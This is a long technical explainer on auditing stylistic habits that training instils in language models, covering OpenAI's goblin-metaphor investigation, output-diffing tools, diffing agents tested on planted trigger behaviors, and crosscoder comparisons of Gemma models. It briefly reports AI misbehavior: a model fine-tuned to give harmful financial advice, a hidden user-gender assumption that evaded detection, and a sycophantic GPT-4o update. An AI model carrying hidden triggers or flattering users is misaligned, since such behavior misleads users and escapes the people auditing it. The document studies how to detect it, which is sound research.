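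The test was too small, since zero mentions in ten answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. It also didn't measure the habit, which is bringing up goblins unprompted in metaphors. A model may do that often without ever naming "goblin" as its favorite word. A better test would use thousands of ordinary questions that have nothing to do with creatures.

andreea criticizes OpenAI's account for leaving out absolute rates, confidence intervals, a breakdown by task, and what kind of reward the Nerdy signal was. A more basic objection is that the first investigation began with complaints about overfamiliarity, and OpenAI didn't report whether that had increased. Goblins are easy to count. If the same reward also changed the model's sentence structure, its humor or the frequency of its compliments, a search for creature words would have missed it.

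### The retraining that would settle the cause

Only OpenAI could run the decisive experiment. The company would fine-tune one starting checkpoint on the original data and another on data without the creature metaphors. It would then train each checkpoint twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without it, keeping the Nerdy prompts in all four runs.

| | Original fine-tuning data | Filtered fine-tuning data |
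|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy reward | A | B |
| Without the Nerdy reward | C | D |

If goblins are more common in B than in D, including in answers without the Nerdy prompt, then the reward can cause transfer without any reused creature metaphors. If they are more common in C than in D, the reused answers can sustain the habit without the reward. If the increase in A is much larger than these two effects combined, that would mean the reward and the reused answers strengthen each other's effect. Removing a reward gives the remaining ones more relative weight, so C and D should include a substitute, such as a personality reward that ignores metaphors.

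Each cell needs several runs. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small chat model 60 times, using two versions of the reward question and 30 random seeds for each. The runs used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models ranged from one that declared its love for the universe to one that wrote hyphenated word salad. These models chose their own rewards, which probably made them diverge far more than a fixed reward would. Still, with only one run per cell, an auditor couldn't tell whether a change came from the Nerdy reward or from the random seed.

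Changes in the use of rare words also take large samples to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a word's rise from 1 answer in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, an auditor needs about 23,500 answers from each model, before allowing for differences between runs.

### A procedure for other teams

OpenAI says its investigation produced new tools for auditing model behavior but doesn't describe them. Other developers can still use its published procedure if they add the missing controls.

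1. Collect suspected habits from users and staff. In an approach that OpenAI had published three months before the goblin report, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses reasoning models to find unknown faults from the way users respond. This step needs samples of real conversations, labeled with the model version.
2. Count the habit by model version, system prompt, product and type of task, and read a sample of the matches. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Then run the same user messages under different system prompts.
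3. Compare training answers with and without the habit, task by task, for every reward signal. The logs must contain each answer's full text, task, dataset, system prompt and training step, and its score from each reward before the system combines them. A total score isn't enough. Tasks where all of the answers have the habit, or none do, contribute nothing, so the report should give the number of usable tasks and the size of the uplift.
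4. Score edited versions of the same answers with the suspect reward, including a version that replaces the habit with something similar. This requires a saved copy of the reward model or grading prompt as it was during training.
5. Measure the habit at regular checkpoints, on fixed prompts, both where the reward applied and where it didn't.
6. Search the fine-tuning and preference data of later models. Every example needs a record of who or what wrote it, and under which system prompt, or nobody can tell reused model answers from human text.
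7. Retrain without the suspect reward, at a smaller scale if necessary. To limit transfer in future runs, Zhao and colleagues penalize changes in the answers a model gives with no system prompt. After they trained one model to mention goblins under a generic assistant prompt, this cut the rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly.
8. Measure the repaired model on the same prompts, and look for new habits that have taken the old one's place.

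A team that keeps these logs can run the third step on every word in the training answers instead of waiting for someone to notice a strange one. It can then list the words each reward favors most, correcting for the number of words tested. That list might have included "goblin" before GPT-5.1 was released.

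## Unknown differences: comparing the outputs of two Gemini versions

OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because someone on its staff had already noticed them. To find habits that nobody has noticed, an auditor can have a program compare two models' answers to the same prompts, propose differences, and check each one on new prompts. This open-ended form of output diffing doesn't require the models' weights, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

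Researchers have tested these methods on successive releases of commercial models, on models with planted instructions, and on models that had been through extra supervised fine-tuning. None of these tests compared the checkpoints immediately before and after reinforcement learning, so they show that the methods can find differences but not whether reinforcement learning caused any of them.

### Proposing differences and checking them

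People who use several chat models can often tell which one wrote an answer. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) automates this judgement. GPT-4o reads two models' answers to a few prompts at a time and proposes axes on which they differ, such as formal to friendly. Two LLM judges then decide which answer in each pair is further along each axis. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie. The system discards axes on which the judges seldom agree or the two models hardly differ. It then looks for new axes in the pairs where the remaining ones fail to show which model wrote which answer.

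A comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena conversations found that Llama was more humorous, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. The ten best axes of difference identified the model behind an answer 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a ready-made list of ten common differences. But they predicted users' votes only about 61% of the time, no better than the ready-made list, so the features that best distinguish two models aren't necessarily the ones users care about.

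The language model that proposes differences also limits what the system can find. When comparing ChatGPT's answers with people's, VibeCheck found most of the differences that 200 annotators had identified but missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts.

### A language model or an autoencoder

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two later methods. Both start with one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and produce a list of claims such as "Model A uses more tables".

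The LLM-based method has four steps.

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" become the same sentence. It then converts the sentences to embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarizes each group as one claim.
4. The program restores the names and counts which model each difference pointed to. It discards the group if neither model accounts for at least 65% of the differences.

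The other method, from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), uses a sparse autoencoder. A separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every answer, and the autoencoder converts its internal activations into 65,536 features. Because the same reader processes both sets of answers, the method doesn't require access to the internals of the models being compared. The program records which features are active anywhere in each answer, then selects those whose frequency differs most between the two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash labels these features from examples and summarizes them as claims.

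Kempf and colleagues used the same method as Jiang and colleagues, except that they gave the reader the prompt as well as the answer. The prompt matters because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" The program still records only the features active in the answer.

Jiang and colleagues found that the autoencoder method revealed larger differences than their LLM-based alternatives and cost between half and an eighth as much, mainly because its features can be reused in later comparisons. In the tests by Kempf and colleagues, however, an improved LLM-based method did about as well overall as the autoencoder method. Jiang and colleagues also used the autoencoder method to follow OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They found, for example, that answers began to offer personalized follow-ups with GPT-4.1.

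### Why a claim needs two scores

A claim can fit the answers that inspired it and fail on others, so Kempf and colleagues tested each one on 500 new prompts. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the claim and both answers in random order, without knowing which model the claim favored. For prompt $i$, let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge picked the model that the claim predicted, −1 if it picked the other model, and 0 if it picked neither. With $n$ prompts, the claim's frequency and accuracy are

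$$f = \frac{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc} = \frac{\#\{i : J_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}$$

Frequency measures how often the judge sees a difference, and accuracy measures how often that difference goes in the predicted direction.

Suppose one claim is that model A uses more tables. The judge sees a difference on 50 of the 500 prompts and picks A every time, so the frequency is 10% and the accuracy is 100%. Another claim is that A's answers are clearer. The judge picks a model on all 500 prompts, A 275 times and B 225 times, so the frequency is 100% and the accuracy is 55%. A single score that subtracts wrong picks from right ones gives both claims 50 out of 500, or 10%. In general, this score equals $f(2\,\mathrm{acc} - 1)$, where $f$ is the frequency and $\mathrm{acc}$ is the accuracy, so a rare but reliable difference can get the same score as a common but weak one.

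The evidence is also much stronger for the claim about tables, where chance is practically ruled out, than for the claim about clarity. If the models didn't differ in clarity and the judge chose at random, the chance of it picking A at least 275 times would be about 1.4%. Among 40 independent claims of this kind, the chance that at least one would reach 275 by luck is about 44%.

### Tables and formulas in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

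Kempf and colleagues applied both methods to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025. The table shows some of the claims.

| Claim | Method | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview uses tables to organize information | LLM | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Preview uses the pipe and hyphen characters of Markdown tables | Autoencoder | 9.2% | 95.7% |
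| Preview uses clear formatting, headings and distinct sections | LLM | 87.4% | 70.0% |
| Preview uses more headings and lists | Autoencoder | 72.4% | 78.7% |
| Preview uses more mathematical symbols and units | Autoencoder | 18.8% | 78.7% |
| Stable version prefers continuous narrative | LLM | 15.6% | 84.6% |

They then counted the formatting directly. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Formulas in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%, respectively. The judge's scores for the first claim imply that the preview used tables more on 11.0% of prompts and the stable version on 0.4%. These figures are close to the direct counts.

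A direct count matters because Gemini 2.5 Flash both helped write the claims and judged them. It will neither propose nor confirm a difference it can't detect. A program that searches for table syntax doesn't have this limitation.

Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how interesting each claim was, from 1 to 5. Both claims about tables got the lowest score, because the raters had instructions to penalize purely stylistic differences. An auditor who sorted the claims by this score would have put the best-supported stylistic change at the bottom.

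The odds of a table rose about 23-fold. By the formula from the first section, reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient of 0.1 could produce this rise from a reward bonus of 0.31 for tables, equivalent to raters preferring the table 58% of the time. But fine-tuning on a few thousand examples containing tables might do the same, and we can't tell from the outputs alone which happened.

### A length difference that only one method found

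Another test compared Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods found that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice. The LLM-based method's wording of this claim was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of prompts.

The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, while the original's averaged 496. Only the LLM-based method's results included this difference, though a user would probably notice it first. The claim that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%.

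The omission probably occurs because the autoencoder method records only whether a feature was active anywhere in an answer, which discards the number of tokens. This can also create misleading differences. Suppose a feature has a 0.1% chance of being active on any token, for both models. It will appear in about 7% of answers with 68 tokens and 39% of answers with 496. The program would report a large gap in the feature's frequency, although both models use it at the same rate per token. An auditor who finds a large difference in length should therefore recheck the other differences on answers of similar length.

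The methods also produced different descriptions of the same behavior. The LLM-based method's description was "advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful", while one of the autoencoder method's was about connecting words such as "as" and "or" in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. That much detail can help in a style audit because a script can easily check a claim about particular words or symbols.

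### A hidden assumption that both methods missed

The third test used a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption shows in its answers to questions such as what to wear to a wedding. Both methods failed to detect it. They instead found shorter, less detailed answers and occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning.

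Kempf and colleagues investigated whether the methods or the prompts were at fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal an assumption about gender. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models, and judges found the assumption in fewer than 7% of either model's answers, with no significant difference between the models. A larger test on 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The fine-tuned model had the habit, but these prompts didn't bring it out.

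The judging was unreliable too. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled only one of them as assuming a female user.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* criticizes earlier comparisons between fine-tuned models and their base models for not isolating the unusual behaviors that auditors are looking for. With access to the model's weights, an auditor could also compare internal activations, which might reveal an assumption that the model rarely states.

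### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

A model's answer shows only the tokens it happened to choose. If an auditor can also see the probabilities of the tokens it might have chosen, small changes become easier to detect. Kempf and colleagues tried this on the two Gemini versions. They took an answer that one version had written, gave it to both versions, and scored each position by

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{H_1 + H_2}$$

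KL is the divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of those predictions, which are high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The score is highest where each version gives one token a high probability and the two tokens differ. It is low in the middle of a story that could continue in many ways.

Kempf and colleagues sampled 20 continuations from each version at the highest-scoring positions. Before one formula, the preview always wrote double dollar signs, which put the formula on its own line, while the stable version always wrote single ones, which keep it within the sentence. In a set of anniversary messages, the preview marked the options with headings and the stable version used bold text. They were disappointed that the method found little except formatting differences, but an auditor of style would want to know about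 them.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) also compares probabilities, but on existing text rather than the models' own answers. It represents each word in a large collection of documents by its embedding in context and the probabilities that two models gave it. A sparse autoencoder trained on these representations finds groups of similar words that one model predicts better than the other.

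The method was used to compare Llama 2 7B with its Chat version, and OLMo 2 7B with its DPO checkpoint. Neither comparison isolates reinforcement learning, because both start from a base model. Llama 2 Chat was worse than its base model at predicting the documents overall, but better on 17 of the 26 groups the method found for that pair. In both families, the later model was better at predicting conversational phrases.

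A model that predicts a phrase better in somebody else's text won't necessarily write that phrase more often. Tjuatja and Neubig tested this link with the 13-billion-parameter base models of the two families. They used the groups to predict which model would use each of eight strings more, then checked 500 texts from each model. Six predictions were correct and statistically significant at the 5% level. Three of them, about tabs, web addresses and commas, would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. They didn't run this check on the chat models, so we don't know whether the differences in what those models predict also appear in what they write.

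A newer method also works on unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gives a model and its fine-tuned version passages from the web, records the tokens at each position whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, and counts which tokens appear most often in these lists. In one test, the model had been fine-tuned on invented facts about cake baking and code comments. Grouping the tokens that rose together gave one group about baking, one about code, and one made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Fine-tuning had thus made a stylistic feature more likely, even though it had nothing to do with the facts the model was meant to learn.

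### Agents that write their own prompts

A habit that appears only in enthusiastic diary entries will hardly show up in 1,000 ordinary chats, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team built "diffing agents", language models that write their own prompts as they search for differences.

Each run begins with a short seed prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. The agent sends it to both models, then tries prompts on other subjects. It has ten turns and can request up to five answers per prompt from each model. It sees only the answers, not the models' reasoning. When it sees a pattern, it has to test the pattern on different prompts and look for counterexamples. It is told to assume that the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence that they differ, and to report no difference if the pattern doesn't hold.

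For each pair of models, the researchers ran the agent with 50 different seeds, which produced nearly 50 findings, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting. One of the three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro was that Gemini 3 Pro often added emoji when a prompt called for an enthusiastic tone in a spoken script, a product review or a diary entry. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided emoji and used capital letters and exclamation marks instead.

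An overall emoji count might have shown a small rise, but not when the emoji appear. That matters for judging the change, because emoji are useless in a script someone will read aloud, but some readers may enjoy them in a review.

Comparisons of other pairs also revealed verbal habits. After writing code from scratch, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite often added the heading "Key improvements and explanations:", although there was no earlier version to improve. In stories about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash made every hero a man and often named him Elias Thorne. "Elias" was also among the recurring words Hamilton and Mimno found in stories by other current models.

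These findings held up when the researchers spot-checked them, but an agent's small samples show only roughly how common a habit is. If a model uses emoji in five answers out of five, its true rate could still be as low as 55%. For each finding, an auditor should count how often the habit appears in answers to a few hundred new prompts of the relevant kind.

### What an agent finds when nothing has changed

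An agent that checks many features will also find some differences by chance. Suppose two copies of the same model each use some feature in half of their answers. The chance that one copy uses it in all five of its answers to a prompt and the other in none is 1 in 512. An agent that looks for 50 such features on each of ten prompts would find, on average, about one perfect split between identical models. The pattern would probably disappear on the next prompt, so the agent has to test it again before reporting it.

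Google DeepMind tested how often the agent reports false differences by giving it the same model twice, so any difference it reported was false. The rate of false reports was generally low, and the researchers expect it to fall further if one agent proposes differences and another, starting fresh, tests them.

An auditor can run a similar check on any measurement. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) randomly splits repeated runs of one coding agent into two halves, measures how much the halves differ, and repeats this with 100 random splits. It then compares the differences between agents with this baseline. For tables in Gemini's answers, an auditor could collect four answers per prompt from one version and split them the same way. If the two halves rarely differ by more than 1 percentage point, random sampling is very unlikely to explain a gap of 13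 points between versions.

This control covers only the randomness in a model's answers, not the variation between training runs that Zhong's experiment showed.

### Planted habits

To find out what the agent misses, Google DeepMind planted differences in one of two otherwise identical models. Each difference had a trigger and a behavior, such as replying in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The researchers added the instruction that produced the behavior only when another language model confirmed that the trigger was present, because including it in every conversation could have changed other answers too.

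A finding scored 0.5 for the correct trigger and 0.5 for the correct behavior, with half credit for a narrower version of either. In one run, the agent earned full marks for reporting that the model answered in French when English prompts were shorter than about 175 characters. The agent was generally better at identifying the behavior than the trigger, so an auditor should treat the reported trigger as a first guess and test prompts just outside it.

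These behaviors were so odd that an agent could often find them by looking at one model alone. The researchers therefore planted subtler ones and compared the diffing agent with a nearly identical one that saw only the altered model. To create the subtler behaviors, they sampled ordinary answers from a model and had it rewrite them with one change: about 10% more words, the reverse of its usual LaTeX use, or different indentation in Python code. The diffing agent did better for almost every combination of trigger and behavior.

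In one case, the planted change made the model switch its indentation when the prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent reported that one model indented by four spaces and the other by two, but it missed the trigger. The agent with a single model instead reported that almost all vampires and chefs in the model's stories were called Elias. That may well be true, but an agent that sees only one model can't tell which of its unusual habits are new.

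The added length shows most clearly why a comparison is necessary, because an auditor can't tell from a 220-word answer alone that it would otherwise have been 200 words long. Even with both models, the difference is hard to see in a few answers. If the length of answers to the same prompt typically varies by 20%, an auditor needs about 70 pairs of answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase.

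The agent also failed the hidden-gender test, even though it wrote its own prompts. It found that the fine-tuned Gemma wrote short single paragraphs, used little formatting and no longer identified itself as an AI in conversations about safety. Google DeepMind's researchers attribute this to the test model, whose fine-tuning had changed much more than the intended behavior. But ordinary training also changes many things at once, so auditors of real models will face the same problem. VibeCheck's last step suggests a remedy. Once auditors have confirmed the obvious differences, they can set those aside and search for what remains. With Gemma, that would mean telling the agent to ignore length and formatting.

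### Tracing a phrase to its training data

When an auditor can't get the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, the fine-tuning data can sometimes reveal where a habit came from.

Jiang and colleagues found an example in Tülu 3, the open chat model from the first section. They ran their autoencoder on 10,000 of its supervised fine-tuning examples and looked for prompt features that tended to occur with unexpected answer features. Mathematical prompts often came with answers containing "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction the developers had given to the model that wrote the examples.

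They then gave Tülu 3 new prompts and found that it had picked up the phrase. The model used the phrase most on problems that, like many of the training examples, had several parts and a named character. It sometimes did so even when such a problem was about coding instead of mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different chat model built on the same base model, never used the phrase.

Jiang and colleagues found an odd phrase that one of the two chat models used and the other didn't. The phrase was already in the fine-tuning data, attached to the same kinds of prompts, which explains the difference more directly than a reward does. Judged from the models' answers alone, the phrase would have looked much like a verbal habit that a reward had amplified.

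## Inside Gemma: which internal features did tuning change?

All the comparisons so far rely on what models write or predict. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Google does for Gemma, an auditor can also compare the internal activations of two versions as they process the same text. Researchers used this approach to investigate why a preference-tuned Gemma model had climbed a public leaderboard. Their tool, the crosscoder, can wrongly label a feature as new when it existed before tuning, so its results depend on how the researchers trained it.

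### One set of features for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. The autoencoders in earlier sections processed finished answers or preference data instead. The auditor gives both models the same text and records the activations of one layer, which produces a pair of vectors, $h^A$ and $h^B$, for each token.

An encoder reads the pair and gives each feature $j$ a single strength $f_j$, which is zero for most features. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the shared strengths:

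$$\hat h^A = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B + b^B$$

So every feature has one strength but two directions, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$. The vectors $b^A$ and $b^B$ are constants. In the original version, which Anthropic developed, training minimises

$$\|h^A - \hat h^A\|^2 + \|h^B - \hat h^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|\right)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is the L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active features small. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that adding the two decoder lengths separately encourages features that belong to only one model.

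If only model B needs a feature, training should shrink its direction in A's decoder to zero. The auditor therefore compares the lengths, or norms, of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^B\| - \|d_j^A\|}{\max(\|d_j^A\|, \|d_j^B\|)} + 1\right)$$

A score near 0 means the feature belongs to model A, a score near 0.5 means both models share it, and a score near 1 means it belongs to model B.

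Suppose each model's activations consist of two numbers. On some token, the base model has (4, 0) and the chat model has (4, 3). A question feature has strength 4 and direction (1, 0) in both decoders. An apology feature has strength 3, with direction (0, 0) in the base decoder and (0, 1) in the chat decoder. Together they rebuild both vectors exactly. The question feature scores 0.5 and the apology feature scores 1, so the apology feature appears to be new in the chat model.

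### How the penalty makes an old feature look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look new when it isn't.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose the base model also represents apologies, but more weakly, so that its activations are really (4, 0.9). If the apology feature contributes an amount $u$ to the base model's reconstruction, the cost is

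$$(0.9 - u)^2 + \lambda u$$

The best value is $u = 0.9 - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 2$, the penalty removes the base model's apology direction, while the chat model's contribution falls only from 3 to 2. The feature therefore scores 1, even though the base model represents apologies at 30% of the chat model's strength.

The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature into two. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the question feature above has a penalty of 4 × (1 + 1) = 8. A base-only copy and a chat-only copy, each with strength 4, would rebuild the same activations with the same total penalty, 4 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 8. The loss therefore doesn't favor the single shared feature over the split, and an auditor would count the chat-only copy as new.

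Latent scaling detects both problems. For each supposedly chat-only feature, it takes the chat model's direction and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a target $y$ over many tokens:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\| \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y(x) \right\|^2$$

To detect shrinkage, the auditor takes whatever the other features leave unexplained in each model's activations as the target, then divides the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for a shared one. For the apology feature it is 0.9/3 = 0.3, which is above Minder and colleagues' cutoff of 0.2, so the feature doesn't count as chat-specific. To detect decoupling, the auditor repeats the calculation with each model's reconstruction as the target, because a base-only copy of the feature would show up there.

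They also recommend a different training method, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of tokens, an average of $k$ per token, and sets the rest to zero. It has no penalty on decoder length, so there is no penalty for keeping a weak direction in the base decoder. It also discourages duplicate features, because a pair would use two of the limited activations where one would be enough.

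BatchTopK also has a bias, toward shared features. A shared feature that reduces each model's error by 0.6 has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK favours it over a feature that reduces one model's error by 1.0 and the other's by nothing. The crosscoder may therefore never learn a feature for a small change that affects only one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a related effect of competition between features in crosscoders with the L1 penalty. Features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. When the researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and penalised those less, the exclusive features became easier to interpret.

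Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, used a simpler method: they subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. In the example, (4, 3) minus (4, 0.9) is (0, 2.1), so the question feature cancels out, leaving only what changed for the autoencoder to learn. But the difference alone doesn't show whether apologies are new or only stronger, since a rise from 0 to 2.1 would look the same as a rise from 0.9 to 3.

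### Gemma 2 2B before and after chat tuning

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, so their results cover all training after pretraining and don't isolate reinforcement learning. They trained crosscoders on the model's middle layer, using 73,728 features, of which about 100 were active per token.

The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, but latent scaling showed that most of them weren't specific to the chat model. Among the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ in a BatchTopK crosscoder, more were chat-specific by the same test. The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features with nearly the same direction, and 60% of these pairs were mostly active in different contexts. A model can apparently use a concept in new contexts without changing how it represents it. A chat model that starts apologising in new situations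 therefore may not need a new apology feature.

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were easy to interpret. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" (57.1) and much less to "When are people scared?" (15.7). Others responded to false statements by the user, requests for a rewrite, jokes, and instructions about answer length. The length feature could matter for style, but responding to a length instruction is different from making answers longer when nobody has asked.

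To test whether the features affected behavior, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Each percentage below is the share of the original gap that an intervention closed over nine tokens near the start of the answer.

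| What the researchers added to the base model's activations | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| All features (either crosscoder) | 78% |
| BatchTopK, half of the 3,176 features with higher $\Delta$ | 50% |
| BatchTopK, half with lower $\Delta$ | 6% |

With the L1 crosscoder, the half of the features with lower $\Delta$ did better than the half with higher $\Delta$, so the norm comparison was misleading for that crosscoder. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over whole answers with either crosscoder.

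The gap between the models was more than three times as large in these early tokens as over whole answers, which fits Lin and colleagues' earlier finding that chat tuning mostly affects the beginning of an answer. Much of the chat model's behavior may also have a simpler explanation. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at only those markers worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features.

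The crosscoder also missed a lot. Dumas and colleagues report that the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed about 60% of the gap by itself, as much as the part it captured. The two parts overlap, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. The difference autoencoder's features closed 88% of the gap, while the part it failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. Even a version with 2,304 features closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't come from having more features.

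### A preference-tuned Gemma on the leaderboard

Gemma-2-9b-it is Google's finished 9-billion-parameter chat model. The SimPO paper tuned it further on pairs of better and worse answers, using a method similar to DPO. SimPO uses the model's own average log-probability per token as the reward, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reference model. Gemma-2-9b-it wrote the answers before this training began, so the training isn't online reinforcement learning. Comparing the two models therefore isolates the effect of one stage of preference tuning, but not of reinforcement learning.

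*SimPO* (2024) reports that the tuned model rose from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena, and from 51.1 to 72.4 and 40.8 to 59.1 on two instruction-following benchmarks. Its scores on independent outcomes barely changed, moving from 87.4 to 88.0 in mathematics and from 72.7 to 72.2 in general knowledge.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) asked whether SimPO had improved the model's abilities or only its presentation. They first compared the two models' Arena ratings, with and without style control. The table shows how many points higher the SimPO version scored.

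| | Ordinary rating | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +20 | +15 |
| Chinese | +40 | +27 |
| Creative writing | +33 | +26 |
| Coding | +19 | +6 |
| Mathematics | +10 | −12 |

A 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO's improvements may be largely superficial. Style control removes all or most of the gain in mathematics and coding, but only a quarter of it overall. The remaining 15 points may still include effects of tone, which style control does not adjust for. They give no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

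### No new features in the direct comparison

To look for the cause inside the models, Boughorbel and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 features on layer 20 of the chat model and the SimPO version, using 200 million tokens of web pages and chats. They found no feature exclusive to either model. Most scores were between 0.3 and 0.6.

These results suggest that tuning a finished chat model changes its preferences within a narrow range of behavior and adds few new internal features. To write more lists, for example, the model would only need to use its existing list features more often. However, the crosscoder may also have missed real differences. BatchTopK favors shared features, and both models were run on the same existing text, so the crosscoder never processed the SimPO model's own answers.

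Dumas and colleagues ask whether model diffing could have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release. This result is discouraging for that use, because the versions before and after the update had both been through chat training.

### Counting features against the base model

After the direct comparison failed, Boughorbel and colleagues compared each tuned model with the base model, Gemma-2-9b-pt. They used latent scaling to select features the base model lacked, and found 113 in the chat model and 92 in the SimPO version.

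Claude 3 Opus labeled each feature by reading the documents that activated it most strongly, then writing a short name, a description and a level of confidence. In another step, it sorted the features into 30 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven classes. The researchers then calculated each class's share of a model's features and compared the shares.

The published percentages correspond to counts out of 112 features for the chat model and 89 for the SimPO version. The table shows those counts next to the published changes in share.

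| Class | Chat model | SimPO | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Format and structure control | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
| User interaction management | 16 | 11 | −13.5% |
| Specialised capabilities | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

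The 32.8% rise in safety comes from one additional feature and a smaller total, so it is not as large a change as it sounds. The individual categories have even smaller counts.

| Category | Chat model | SimPO | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Factual verification | 2 | 3 | +88.8% |
| Sexual content filtering | 5 | 7 | +76.2% |
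| Code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
| Structured output generation | 8 | 4 | −37.1% |
| Query classification | 10 | 5 | −37.1% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

Chance could easily produce these differences. If the five hallucination-detection features were randomly distributed among the two models' features, the SimPO version would have one or none of them about 26% of the time. A chi-square test on all seven classes gives $p \approx 0.9$, so two sets of features drawn from the same mixture would differ at least this much about 90% of the time.

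That test doesn't even allow for variation between crosscoder training runs. The counts come from two crosscoders, and retraining either one on the same pair of models would probably produce a somewhat different set of features. An auditor could measure this variation by training the chat-versus-base crosscoder several times and comparing the counts, much as Google DeepMind tested its diffing agent by giving it the same model twice.

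Boughorbel and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of Gemma-2-9b-it tuned with DPO. The share of error-handling features rose by 32%, after falling by 28% with SimPO, and the share of safety features fell by 9%, after rising by 33% with SimPO. They interpret these reversals as a difference between the two methods, but the counts are so small that the reversals could also be due to chance.

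### Do the categories separate style from capability?

Even with larger counts, the categories would not show whether SimPO's higher ranking came from style or ability, because a label describes the text that activates a feature, not what the feature does to the model's output. For example, the loss of features labeled "hallucination detection" doesn't show that the model makes up more facts, and the researchers didn't measure whether it did.

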